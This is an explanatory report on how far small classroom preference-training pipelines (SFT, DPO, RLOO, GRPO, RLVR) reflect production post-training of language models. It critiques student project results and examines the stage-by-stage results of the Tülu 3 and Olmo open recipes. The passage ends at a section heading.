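# How far small classroom preference-training pipelines convey production post-training of language models

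## What is preference training, and what could a small version teach about a large one?

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the training that turns such a model into an assistant. Preference training is the part of post-training that uses comparisons. A person or another model marks one of two responses to a prompt as better, and training makes responses like the better one more likely.

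Companies use preference training, over many rounds, on the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the specification for a course project, has students post-train a model with half a billion parameters, using loss functions from the research literature. In this report, a classroom pipeline is an exercise of this kind with a model of no more than about 1.5 billion parameters. Companies use the same equations but different models, data and amounts of computing, so it is far from obvious how much a student who has watched the small version work now knows about the large one.

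### One prompt through the stages

An example prompt is "A museum ticket costs 12 dollars and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay?" The answer is 42 dollars.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model gets the prompt together with a good written answer, and training makes each token of that answer (a word or a piece of a word) more probable. The loss for one example is

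$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example answer, |*y*| is its length in tokens, *y_t* is its *t*-th token, and *y_{<t}* is the tokens before that one. The model, treated as a probability distribution over text, is π_θ, and its parameters are θ. Pretraining uses the same loss, except that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss. After SFT, the model answers the museum question and then stops. But the loss includes only answers to copy, and none to avoid.

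Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a total price, and one response works through 24 + 18 = 42 while another says "around 40 dollars, enjoy your visit!" A human annotator or a judge model (a language model prompted to rate or compare responses) labels the first response chosen and the second rejected. Responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and responses from other models are called off-policy data.

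The older way is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the stronger one wins more often:

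$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

The reward model, with parameters φ, gives each response a score *r*; *y_c* is the chosen response and *y_r* the rejected one. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between their scores into a probability that the annotator prefers *y_c*. If *y_c* scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73; if it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95. Training averages this loss over all pairs. Since only differences matter, a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt, and Stanford warns its students about this.

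Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward, over prompts *x* from a dataset *D* and responses *y* that the model writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures this drift as the average of log(π_θ(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the trained model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. If training exploits the reward model's mistakes too far, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality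 falls, which is called overoptimization.

This step uses policy-gradient algorithms, which sample responses, compare each reward with a baseline, and make responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the remaining reward at every token, and it clips updates to limit how far a token's probability can move in one step. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses neither a second network nor clipping. It samples several responses to one prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares responses within a group, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued for using RLOO in preference training on the ground that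 PPO is needlessly complicated when the starting model is already pretrained.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the newer way, and it skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward *r*, the best policy under the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for the reward and it becomes β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry loss needs nothing but the difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

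$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the worked answer and −3 for the vague one. The model is now about seven times likelier than the SFT model to write the first and twenty times less likely to write the second. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, the probability σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. A modest fall in loss, from 0.69 to 0.47, can therefore accompany a large change in what the model writes. The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so values of −3 and −8 would give the same 0.47, even though the worked answer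 would have become twenty times less likely.

The museum question has one right answer, so a program can check responses to it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named, uses this kind of check. The objective stays the same, except that a function *v*(*x*, *y*) replaces the reward model. The function equals a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose that number is 1 and the model samples four responses, only one of which reaches the correct answer, 42. RLOO gives the correct response an advantage (its reward minus the baseline) of 1 and each wrong one −1/3, while GRPO gives about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

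### Four things a small run might teach

A student who has run a small preference-training pipeline may learn a mechanism, the direction of an effect, its size or threshold, or a ranking of methods. Any of these can carry over to a large pipeline without the others.

A mechanism explains how something comes about. For example, DPO can make a chosen response less likely because only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses enters the loss. This follows from algebra, so it holds for a model of any size. Mechanisms are the safest lessons to carry over from a small pipeline, but a true mechanism may not matter in a large run that lacks the relevant component or has a bigger problem elsewhere. Students learn that the KL penalty is central to the method, yet Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, left it out of their experiments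 on mathematics problems, in line with other large-scale reports. Large runs can also have problems that small ones rarely show. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he has kept updating since, traces two recent policy-gradient algorithms to groups working with very large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. In these models, the token-by-token probability ratios inside PPO and GRPO become unstable. A student with a small dense model is unlikely to encounter that instability or see why the newer algorithms are useful.

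A claim about direction, that an intervention raises a score, is weaker than a claim about mechanism. It can still fail to hold for another model, because most interventions do several things at once and the balance among them changes with the model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for length, raised accuracy by 6.5 points at 0.5 billion, 7.5 at 1.5 billion and 10.0 at 7 billion, but lowered it by 3.8 at 3 billion. The drop may have more to do with formatting than with arithmetic, since the untrained 3-billion model scored 10.7% when answers had to be in the exact format and 62.9% under a lenient reading. A student using the same strict grader would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about SimPO's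 effect.

Results can also change with model size. In Li's runs, SFT helped at every scale, but the gain was 23.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion. Part of the reason must be that the larger model began at 75.8% and had less room to improve, but that can't be the whole reason, because SimPO raised the same model's score by ten points. RLVR also depends on the starting model, because a model learns nothing from prompts it always fails or always solves, so the useful range of difficulty shifts as models improve. Training settings can change with size too. Lambert and colleagues used a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for their 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for their 70-billion-parameter one. Some problems appear only with more compute than any course will use. Khatri and colleagues ran their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some design choices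 became unstable beyond that point.

A ranking is the most fragile of the four because it depends on differences between effect sizes. Two methods can both help at every scale but switch places if one gains faster. Li compared five offline methods, which sample nothing during training, and SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. More compute can also reorder methods when the model stays the same. Khatri and colleagues describe each reinforcement-learning recipe by its performance ceiling and how quickly it approaches that ceiling. A fast recipe with a low ceiling leads in short training runs but falls behind in longer ones.

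Small runs can still be useful for prediction. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses fits on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how a 72-billion-parameter model will learn. Both studies had many points along a curve, which a typical course project lacks, and one model at one size can't show how results change with size. Short runs are also harder to fit because the early part of training can make the curve unstable. Khatri and colleagues usually discarded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run for this reason. Li's entire study, some 240 runs, took about 235 GPU-hours, though the comparison is rough because a small model completes many more training steps per hour.

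### Why open recipes stand in for production

Testing whether a classroom lesson holds in production requires comparing the two, which nobody outside the leading laboratories can do properly. Lambert and colleagues call post-training data and recipes both the most important part of the puzzle and the least transparent. When they checked in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released its post-training data. According to the current edition of Lambert's textbook, from September 2026, the developers of the most complex models still have not published full details of their training.

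The best substitute is an open recipe, a post-training procedure published with its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The two best-documented families, Tülu 3 and OLMo, both come from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 applies SFT, DPO and RLVR to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. OLMo's pretraining is open as well, and *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same broad order, with preference pairs built by delta learning, in which the training signal comes from the gap between a stronger and a weaker model. Checkpoints matter as much as data because they let outsiders measure a model before and after each stage and identify which stage caused a change. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes in language models, includes OLMo and another open family, Apertus, for this reason.

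The open recipes also use much more compute than anything in a course. Li's small runs averaged about one GPU-hour each. DPO for Tülu 3 took 80 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters and about 1,200 at 70 billion. Lambert reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, which comes to roughly 134,000 GPU-hours.

Still, open recipes such as Tülu 3 are a stand-in for production pipelines and differ from them in ways that could matter. Lambert, who is also the first author of *Tülu 3*, writes that open groups could not afford preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, so open recipes rely heavily on judge models where a company can pay people. Tülu 3 also goes through its stages once, while leading closed models go through many rounds. Several recent recipes train a set of specialist models and then distil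 them all into one final model, a step that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do not have. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A classroom result that also appears in Tülu 3 is therefore more credible, but it may still not hold in production. If it fails at 8 or 70 billion parameters, in a pipeline whose settings anyone can inspect, there is little reason to trust it for commercial models.

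## What do students build, and what results do they get?

Several universities publish the assignments in which their students post-train a language model. Stanford also publishes the final reports from CS224R, its deep reinforcement learning course, so anyone can check what its students found and how.

### The assignments

CS224R students can choose a default project or devise their own. In 2025, every team on the default project had to start from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base version of a small model from Alibaba, and write its own code for SFT, DPO and RLOO. Stanford chose two public datasets for the chat half of the project. Students used SmolTalk, a collection of chat responses from GPT-4o, for SFT. They used UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs labeled by GPT-4, to run DPO, train a reward model and supply prompts for RLOO.

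The other half of the project was arithmetic. In a game called Countdown, the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, such as 96 + 97 − 68 to make 125. A program checks the answer. Students had to make their own preference pairs by sampling two responses from their SFT model, using the program to pick the better one, and throwing out ties. So a 2025 student worked with off-policy data on one task and on-policy data on the other, but couldn't compare the two kinds because the prompts and rewards also differed.

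Stanford graded the chat half by win rate, the share of prompts on which Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, scores the student model's response higher than the response from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version. Stanford expected at least 60% from both DPO and RLOO. Students had $100 of cloud credit each to reach this target. Beating Alibaba's model was easier because the test prompts resemble the training prompts, while Alibaba built its model for a much wider range of tasks.

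Stanford estimates that $100 buys more than 200 GPU-hours, which students also need for homework. DPO for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took only 80 GPU-hours, but on much more powerful GPUs than the students have. One student with a T4, an older GPU, had to cut each preference example to 256 tokens to avoid running out of memory.

According to the current course page, Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the default project has been adjusted since spring 2025. Kaushik and Goyal (2026), in *Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained the same half-billion-parameter model on Countdown in three stages: SFT, IPO and RLOO. IPO (identity preference optimization) is a close relative of DPO with a squared loss. It moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss always falls a little as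 the gap widens. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which is also the gap in the museum example (+2 against −3), so IPO would stop widening the gap there while DPO would continue.

Two model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give one student's settings. For preference training, the student used a β of 0.1 and made one pass through a ready-made set of Countdown pairs, the kind of data that students had to build themselves a year earlier (ba144220, 2026, *cs224r-default-project-ipo*). For reinforcement learning, the student gave 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and nothing for malformed output (ba144220, 2026, *cs224r-default-project-rloo*). This run started from the SFT model, not the IPO model, so the two methods were alternatives here rather than successive stages.

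Most of the newer projects seem to be about arithmetic. Stanford's *cs224r final projects* list for 2026 includes dozens of default projects with Countdown in the title and none with UltraFeedback. A student could now finish the default project without training a reward model or reading any pairs of chat responses.

Ohio State University's CSE 5525 (2026) follows an open recipe most closely. Students train Llama-3.2-1B on the SFT mixture that the Allen Institute adapted from Tülu 3 for OLMo 2, then run DPO on the preference mixture for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each student gets $250 of credit on Tinker, a service that runs the training on remote GPUs. Tinker trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's weights, and leaves the weights themselves unchanged.

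The starter code for CSE 5525 already includes DPO, which leaves students more time for measurement. They compare the model before and after DPO on four evaluation sets:

- IFEval, which has instructions that a program can check
- safety prompts from Tülu 3
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- MBPP, a set of short Python tasks

Students in CSE 5525 also have to look for changes in refusals and for losses in factuality or diversity. This baseline work counts for about 70% of the grade. For the rest, they can add noise to the preference labels, vary β or try RLVR, and they can get full credit even if nothing improves. They therefore have more reason to look for damage than students in CS224R, which gave extra credit in 2025 for the top places on a leaderboard.

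Preference training is optional in CS336, a Stanford course on building language models from scratch. *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) mainly covers mathematical reasoning. Students do SFT on worked solutions from DeepSeek R1. They then try expert iteration, in which the model trains on its own correct answers, and GRPO with a program checking the answers.

The optional part, Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), is the most careful of these exercises. It uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, more than five times the size of the model in the required work, and Stanford budgets 24 hours on an H100 GPU for SFT alone. Students then make one pass of DPO over Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people rather than a judge model chose the better response. They measure knowledge, mathematics, chat quality and safety after SFT and again after DPO. The knowledge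 and mathematics tests check for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability from preference training. Students also read ten random failures on each benchmark after SFT and say whether they disagree with the judge model.

New York University's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapts the CS336 assignment and drops the preference part. Students run SFT on the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and GRPO on the instruct version. The staff tell students that the two stages are separate because chaining them will not work in this assignment. The staff also moved GRPO from competition mathematics to Countdown, where gains are easier to see.

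The suggested run has 200 steps, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 400 prompts. With these settings the staff reached about 37% accuracy, and students have to reach 30%. Students then compare variants of the algorithm one at a time, for example with and without division by the group's standard deviation, and keep the better one each time. With 1,024 validation problems, the standard error at 37% accuracy is 1.5 points, so a student can easily keep the wrong variant when the results differ by two or three points.

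### What the reports contain

Four CS224R reports from 2025 give a fair picture of what students find. All four start from Qwen2.5-0.5B and use UltraFeedback for preference training.

| What the students compared | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO and a method labelled GRPO | Win rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, scored by Nemotron | SFT 43.8%; SFT with a length penalty 54.9%; DPO 59.3%; "GRPO" 61.1% |
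| Training data in random order or sorted from easy to hard | Win rate scored by Nemotron; opponent unclear | SFT 80.25%, sorted 84.15%; DPO 86.0%, sorted 90.0%; best of several responses 95.0% |
| DPO with and without sorting | Head to head on 100 prompts, judged by GPT-4o-mini | DPO beat SFT 56 to 42, with 2 ties; sorted DPO beat plain DPO 57 to 43 |
| DPO with and without SFT | Share of test pairs in which the chosen response is the more probable | Base model 52.55%; SFT 52.20%; DPO alone 46.85%; SFT then DPO 51.05% |

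The results in the first row come from a student who worked alone. The methods rank in the order most textbooks would lead one to expect, and the top two come close to Stanford's 60% target. However, almost every difference between one method and the next is open to doubt.

The student lists a baseline of 50.0% and labels it Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base model, although the opponent was the instruct version. The instruct version would score exactly 50.0% against itself, so the baseline was probably set by definition and not measured. If so, the student never found out how the base model does. The SFT model's score of 43.8% supports only the conclusion that it lost to Alibaba's instruct model more often than it won, not the student's conclusion that plain SFT was worse than no training at all.

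The gain of 11 points from the length penalty has a different problem. The penalty in the student's loss is

$$\lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\ \ell(\hat{y}) - \ell(y)\big)^2$$

where *ŷ* is a response sampled from the model, *y* is the example response and ℓ counts tokens. A token count has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters, so ordinary backpropagation through this term changes nothing. The code may have done something that the formula leaves out. But the student also mentions that the runs without a penalty came before stricter early stopping. The training settings allowed up to ten passes over the data at a batch size of 2 (4 with gradient accumulation), and the early model repeated "Confidence: 95%" dozens of times in one response. Stopping sooner could account for much of the improvement.

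The method labelled GRPO is RLOO, since the student's formula uses a leave-one-out baseline and omits GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation. It also trained on scores from Nemotron, the same model that judged the final comparison, while DPO trained only on the UltraFeedback labels. Its lead over DPO is only 1.8 points. If the two win rates are treated as independent, that gap would need about 6,000 test prompts to reach two standard errors, and the student does not report how many were used.

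A team of three got far higher win rates, starting at 80.25% for SFT alone. The difference from the 43.8% above may be mostly due to the opponent. The team names the opponent as the instruct version in one place and as plain Qwen2.5-0.5B in others, and a base model that has not learned to answer and stop is easy to beat. The benefit of sorting the pairs is also uncertain, because the plain and sorted DPO runs may have used different data. Plain DPO used the 10,000 pairs with the widest score gaps, while the team describes the data for sorted DPO as 1,000 such pairs in one passage and a mixture of wide-gap and random pairs in another. The final rise to 95% is close to automatic, because Nemotron selects the highest-scoring of the model's three or five responses and then scores it against a single response from the opponent.

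Another team tested sorting on its own, which is a cleaner design, but used only 100 prompts. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 57 to 43 result about one time in five, and the same is true of DPO's 56 to 42 win over SFT. The team also cites training loss, which fell to about 0.35 within 200 steps with sorting but was still near 0.58 after 800 steps with plain DPO. But the sorted run trained on the easiest pairs first, and loss on easy pairs should fall faster. The team's definition of "easy" is also questionable, because it uses the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. A pair therefore counts as easy even when the model gives the rejected response a much higher probability.

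The experiment in the last row of the table tested whether DPO needs SFT first. The student compared 51.05% with 46.85% and concluded that SFT helps. But the base model, without SFT or DPO, scored highest of the four, and DPO lowered the score whether or not SFT came first, so the results taken at face value are evidence against using DPO.

These results can mislead because the student's measure doesn't match the DPO loss. DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model, while the student checked which response had the higher raw probability. Suppose the reference model gives a long chosen response a log-probability of −150 and a short rejected one −120, and DPO moves them to −148 and −130. The log-ratios are now +2 and −10, which the loss rewards, but the chosen response is still less probable, so the student's measure counts the pair as an error.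 The measure also penalizes long responses, since each additional token lowers the total log-probability. Stanford's CS336 supplement recommends the same shortcut, so the problem isn't specific to this student.

The student also found that DPO loss was about 75% lower after SFT throughout training, and took this as confirmation. But DPO loss starts at 0.69 for any model when the reference is a copy of the starting model, so a large difference from the first steps suggests a mistake in the set-up. The student's report does list implementation bugs among the possible explanations for the poor result without SFT.

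Results on the newer, arithmetic version of the project look more reliable. In one report, average reward on Countdown rose from 0.347 to 0.414 with IPO and to 0.617 with RLOO. A program computes the reward, so there is no opponent model to confuse with another and no learned reward model to exploit. The differences are large, but RLOO trains directly on the reward used for the comparison, while IPO gets it only through a fixed set of pairs. A student may therefore not learn much from the result about tasks without a checkable answer.

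The student who worked alone says that each result comes from a single run, and none of the four reports from 2025 has a table showing the spread across random seeds. This is understandable in a ten-week course with $100 of credit, and the students weren't trying to settle questions about production. But they draw conclusions from such runs, and their teachers encourage them to see a resemblance to production pipelines. CSE 5525 teaches that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably follow a similar pipeline. Cheng, Wu and Tao, in *Diversity-Preserving On-Policy Distillation and Test-Time Verification for Countdown Reasoning*, write that their sequence of SFT, IPO and RLOO "follows modern post-training practice".

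### What a student would come away believing

A student who had done one of these projects and read a few of the others could reasonably believe the following claims, each specific enough to be proved wrong.

1. Every stage improves on the one before, and DPO works badly without SFT. If so, checkpoints from a larger pipeline should get better after each stage on the same tests, and leaving out SFT should hurt there too.
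2. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples beats DPO, and DPO beats SFT. This order should survive a change of model size, equal effort on tuning and a scorer that none of the methods trained on.
3. SFT tolerates poorly chosen settings, DPO much less so, and policy-gradient methods least of all. The student who worked alone found SFT fairly robust, but DPO and especially the supposed GRPO much more sensitive to the learning rate and the KL penalty. The same order should appear in large runs, and for the same reasons.
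4. A higher win rate from a large reward model means better responses. People, or an unrelated judge model, should then agree with the ranking, even late in training.
5. Side effects are easy to see and cheap to fix. Most of the ones in these reports are padding and repetition, which anyone notices after reading a few responses. The belief fails if preference training also changes refusals, factual accuracy or diversity in ways that a win rate hides.
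6. The preference pairs matter less than what one does with them. Students mostly download the pairs and then vary the loss, the order of the data or the sampling. If they are right to do so, replacing the pairs while keeping the loss fixed should make little difference.
7. Production uses the same stages with more computing power. A large pipeline should then contain no component that changes the outcome and that the small version lacks.

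## What do the open recipes do, stage by stage?

Tülu 3's average scores roughly follow the pattern a student may expect of a large pipeline, with every stage improving on the last, but its scores on individual skills follow it less closely. Olmo 3 has since changed what goes into the stages, and a Swiss recipe from October 2026 has changed their order.

### Choosing the SFT data

CS224R students downloaded SmolTalk and started training, but Lambert and colleagues first listed the skills they wanted (knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety) and chose benchmarks for each. They then trained Llama 3.1 on the data from their previous recipe, Tülu 2, to find out which skills lagged behind those of the best available models.

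For each lagging skill, they built data mixtures for that skill alone and kept the one that scored highest on it, ignoring other benchmarks. A model trained only for mathematics gives a rough upper limit on how good a general model could become at mathematics with the same data. They then combined the single-skill mixtures, added or removed datasets where a skill still fell short, and cut down the largest datasets. The final mixture uses 50,000 of the 22 million problems in OpenMathInstruct 2.

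GPT-4o wrote new prompts where public data ran short. Each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, so that the problems would vary. This "persona" method produced about 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 coding problems. The finished SFT mixture has 939,344 prompts.

Public datasets often contain benchmark questions, and a model trained on them would score well without being more capable. Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell inside eight-token runs that it shared with a single training example. If more than 2% of any benchmark's questions had leaked into a dataset, they dropped the dataset or removed the matching examples. They removed 11.3% of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset. Scores fell slightly after this cleaning, as one would expect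 if the models had previously answered some questions from memory.

Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model with one part of the mixture removed at a time showed what each part contributed. Without the mathematics data, GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1, and MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 31.5 to 23.5. Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely moved. Without WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

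These effects are much larger than the variation between random seeds. Five SFT runs with different seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, while each removal lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Seeds mattered more at 70 billion parameters, where three runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 and Lambert and colleagues kept the best one.

Removing the persona data caused the largest drop, lowering the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. But Lambert and colleagues also tested on benchmarks they hadn't looked at during development. One of these, IFEval-OOD, has the same structure as IFEval but different constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The model without persona data scored 18.0 on it, and the full model scored 17.6. So the model seems to have learned the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval from the persona data, but little about following instructions in general. The mathematics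 data generalized better. Removing them lowered the score on DeepMind Mathematics, another unseen benchmark, from 32.3 to 23.3.

Lambert and colleagues also found a bug that could affect students who use gradient accumulation, which saves memory by splitting a batch into pieces and adding up their gradients. A widely used software library averaged the loss over the tokens in each piece and then averaged over the pieces, which changes how much each token counts. If a batch has one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900, every token should have a weight of 1/1000, as it does when the answers are processed together. When they are processed separately, each token of the short answer has a weight of 1/200 and each token of the long one 1/1800, so the short answer's tokens count nine times as much. Lambert and colleagues avoided the problem by summing the loss instead of averaging it.

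### Preference pairs, then checkable answers

The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 goes through its SFT data twice and its 271,409 preference pairs once. GPT-4o labelled most of the pairs. The loss is a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

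In ordinary DPO, a long response can build up a large log-ratio from many small changes, whereas the length-normalized version uses only the average change per token. A student therefore can't copy the value of β from one version to the other. Tülu 3 uses a β of 5, and the museum example uses 0.1. Once the Tülu 3 value is divided by the response length, the two are equal for a response of 50 tokens, since 5/50 is 0.1, and the Tülu 3 setting is ten times smaller for a response of 500 tokens.

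The last stage, RLVR, uses PPO on 29,946 prompts. Half are the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and the other half are instructions with constraints that a program can check. A correct response earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and one that never finishes loses 10. Although a program gives the rewards, Lambert and colleagues also trained a reward model, because PPO's value network worked best when they initialized it from one. They tried adding the reward model's scores to the program's, but this made the results noisier.

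They saved the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and released the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. The published scores on those two benchmarks are therefore slightly inflated.

| Stage | Classroom pipeline | Tülu 3 8B | GPU-hours | Tülu 3 70B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One downloaded set | 939,344 prompts | 192 | 939,344 prompts | 3,200 |
| DPO | 10,000 to 64,000 pairs | 271,409 pairs | 80 | 334,302 pairs | 1,216 |
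| Reinforcement learning | 400 prompts | 29,946 prompts | 520 | 29,946 prompts | 2,880 |
| All three | Just over 200 GPU-hours, homework included | | 792 | | 7,296 |

The figures in the classroom column come from different sources. One CS224R team used 10,000 pairs for DPO, UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts, and the suggested run at New York University uses 400 prompts. The budget is Stanford's.

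The Tülu 3 figures cover only the final runs, and finding the right settings can take far more computing. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the Allen Institute tried four SFT learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 GPU-hours for one stage. According to *Olmo 3*, evaluation took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing the recipe on 7-billion-parameter models.

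### What each stage changed

Lambert and colleagues published scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after every stage.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
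| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

The average rises at each stage. Most of the gain comes from DPO, which added 4.1 points using 80 GPU-hours, while RLVR added 0.4 using 520. But RLVR training targeted only three of the benchmarks, and scores rose on all three. DPO also had an advantage on AlpacaEval, because a judge model labelled its training pairs and a judge model picks the winners on that benchmark. Coding and safety scores fell slightly after DPO.

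DPO added 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues think the main reason is formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and their models began writing LaTeX even when not asked to. This interfered with both the reasoning and the program that extracts the answers. Some of the apparent progress in mathematics may therefore have come from learning to format answers for MATH.

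The stages still rank in the same order on the unseen benchmarks, where the average rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. Coding again got worse, with the BigCodeBench score falling from 11.5 to 9.5 and then 7.4, although the subset has only 148 problems, so the whole drop is about six problems.

RLVR did even less for the 70-billion-parameter model. Its average stayed at 76.2, and its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5, where there was little left to gain. A half-billion-parameter model that a student sees improve greatly on Countdown through reinforcement learning has far more room to improve.

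### Taking the recipe to 405 billion parameters

Lambert and colleagues later applied the recipe to the largest Llama 3.1 model. They had too little computing power to tune the settings properly, so they mostly reused those from the 70-billion-parameter model. These included the learning rates for SFT, DPO and RLVR, which were all lower than at 8 billion parameters. The SFT rate, for example, was 2 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 5 × 10⁻⁶. They doubled the SFT batch size to 256.

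The main change was to the RLVR data. The model already scored 94.2 on GSM8K after DPO, so the developers dropped the GSM8K problems. They also dropped the instruction-following prompts, which had helped little in early runs, leaving only the 7,500 MATH problems. Each step took about 35 minutes on 256 GPUs, and training stopped after 75 steps for lack of computing power. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within the first 25 steps and was still rising when training stopped.

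Part of RLVR's gain on MATH recovered a loss from DPO, which had lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9 before RLVR raised it to 67.3. At 8 and 70 billion parameters, DPO had raised the score by 10.5 and 8.6 points. Lambert and colleagues don't explain the reversal. With one final run at this size and so little tuning, a poorly chosen setting is as plausible a cause as model size. Either way, someone who had tested the recipe carefully at the two smaller sizes would have wrongly predicted that DPO would raise the score here too.

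### Longer reasoning in Olmo 3

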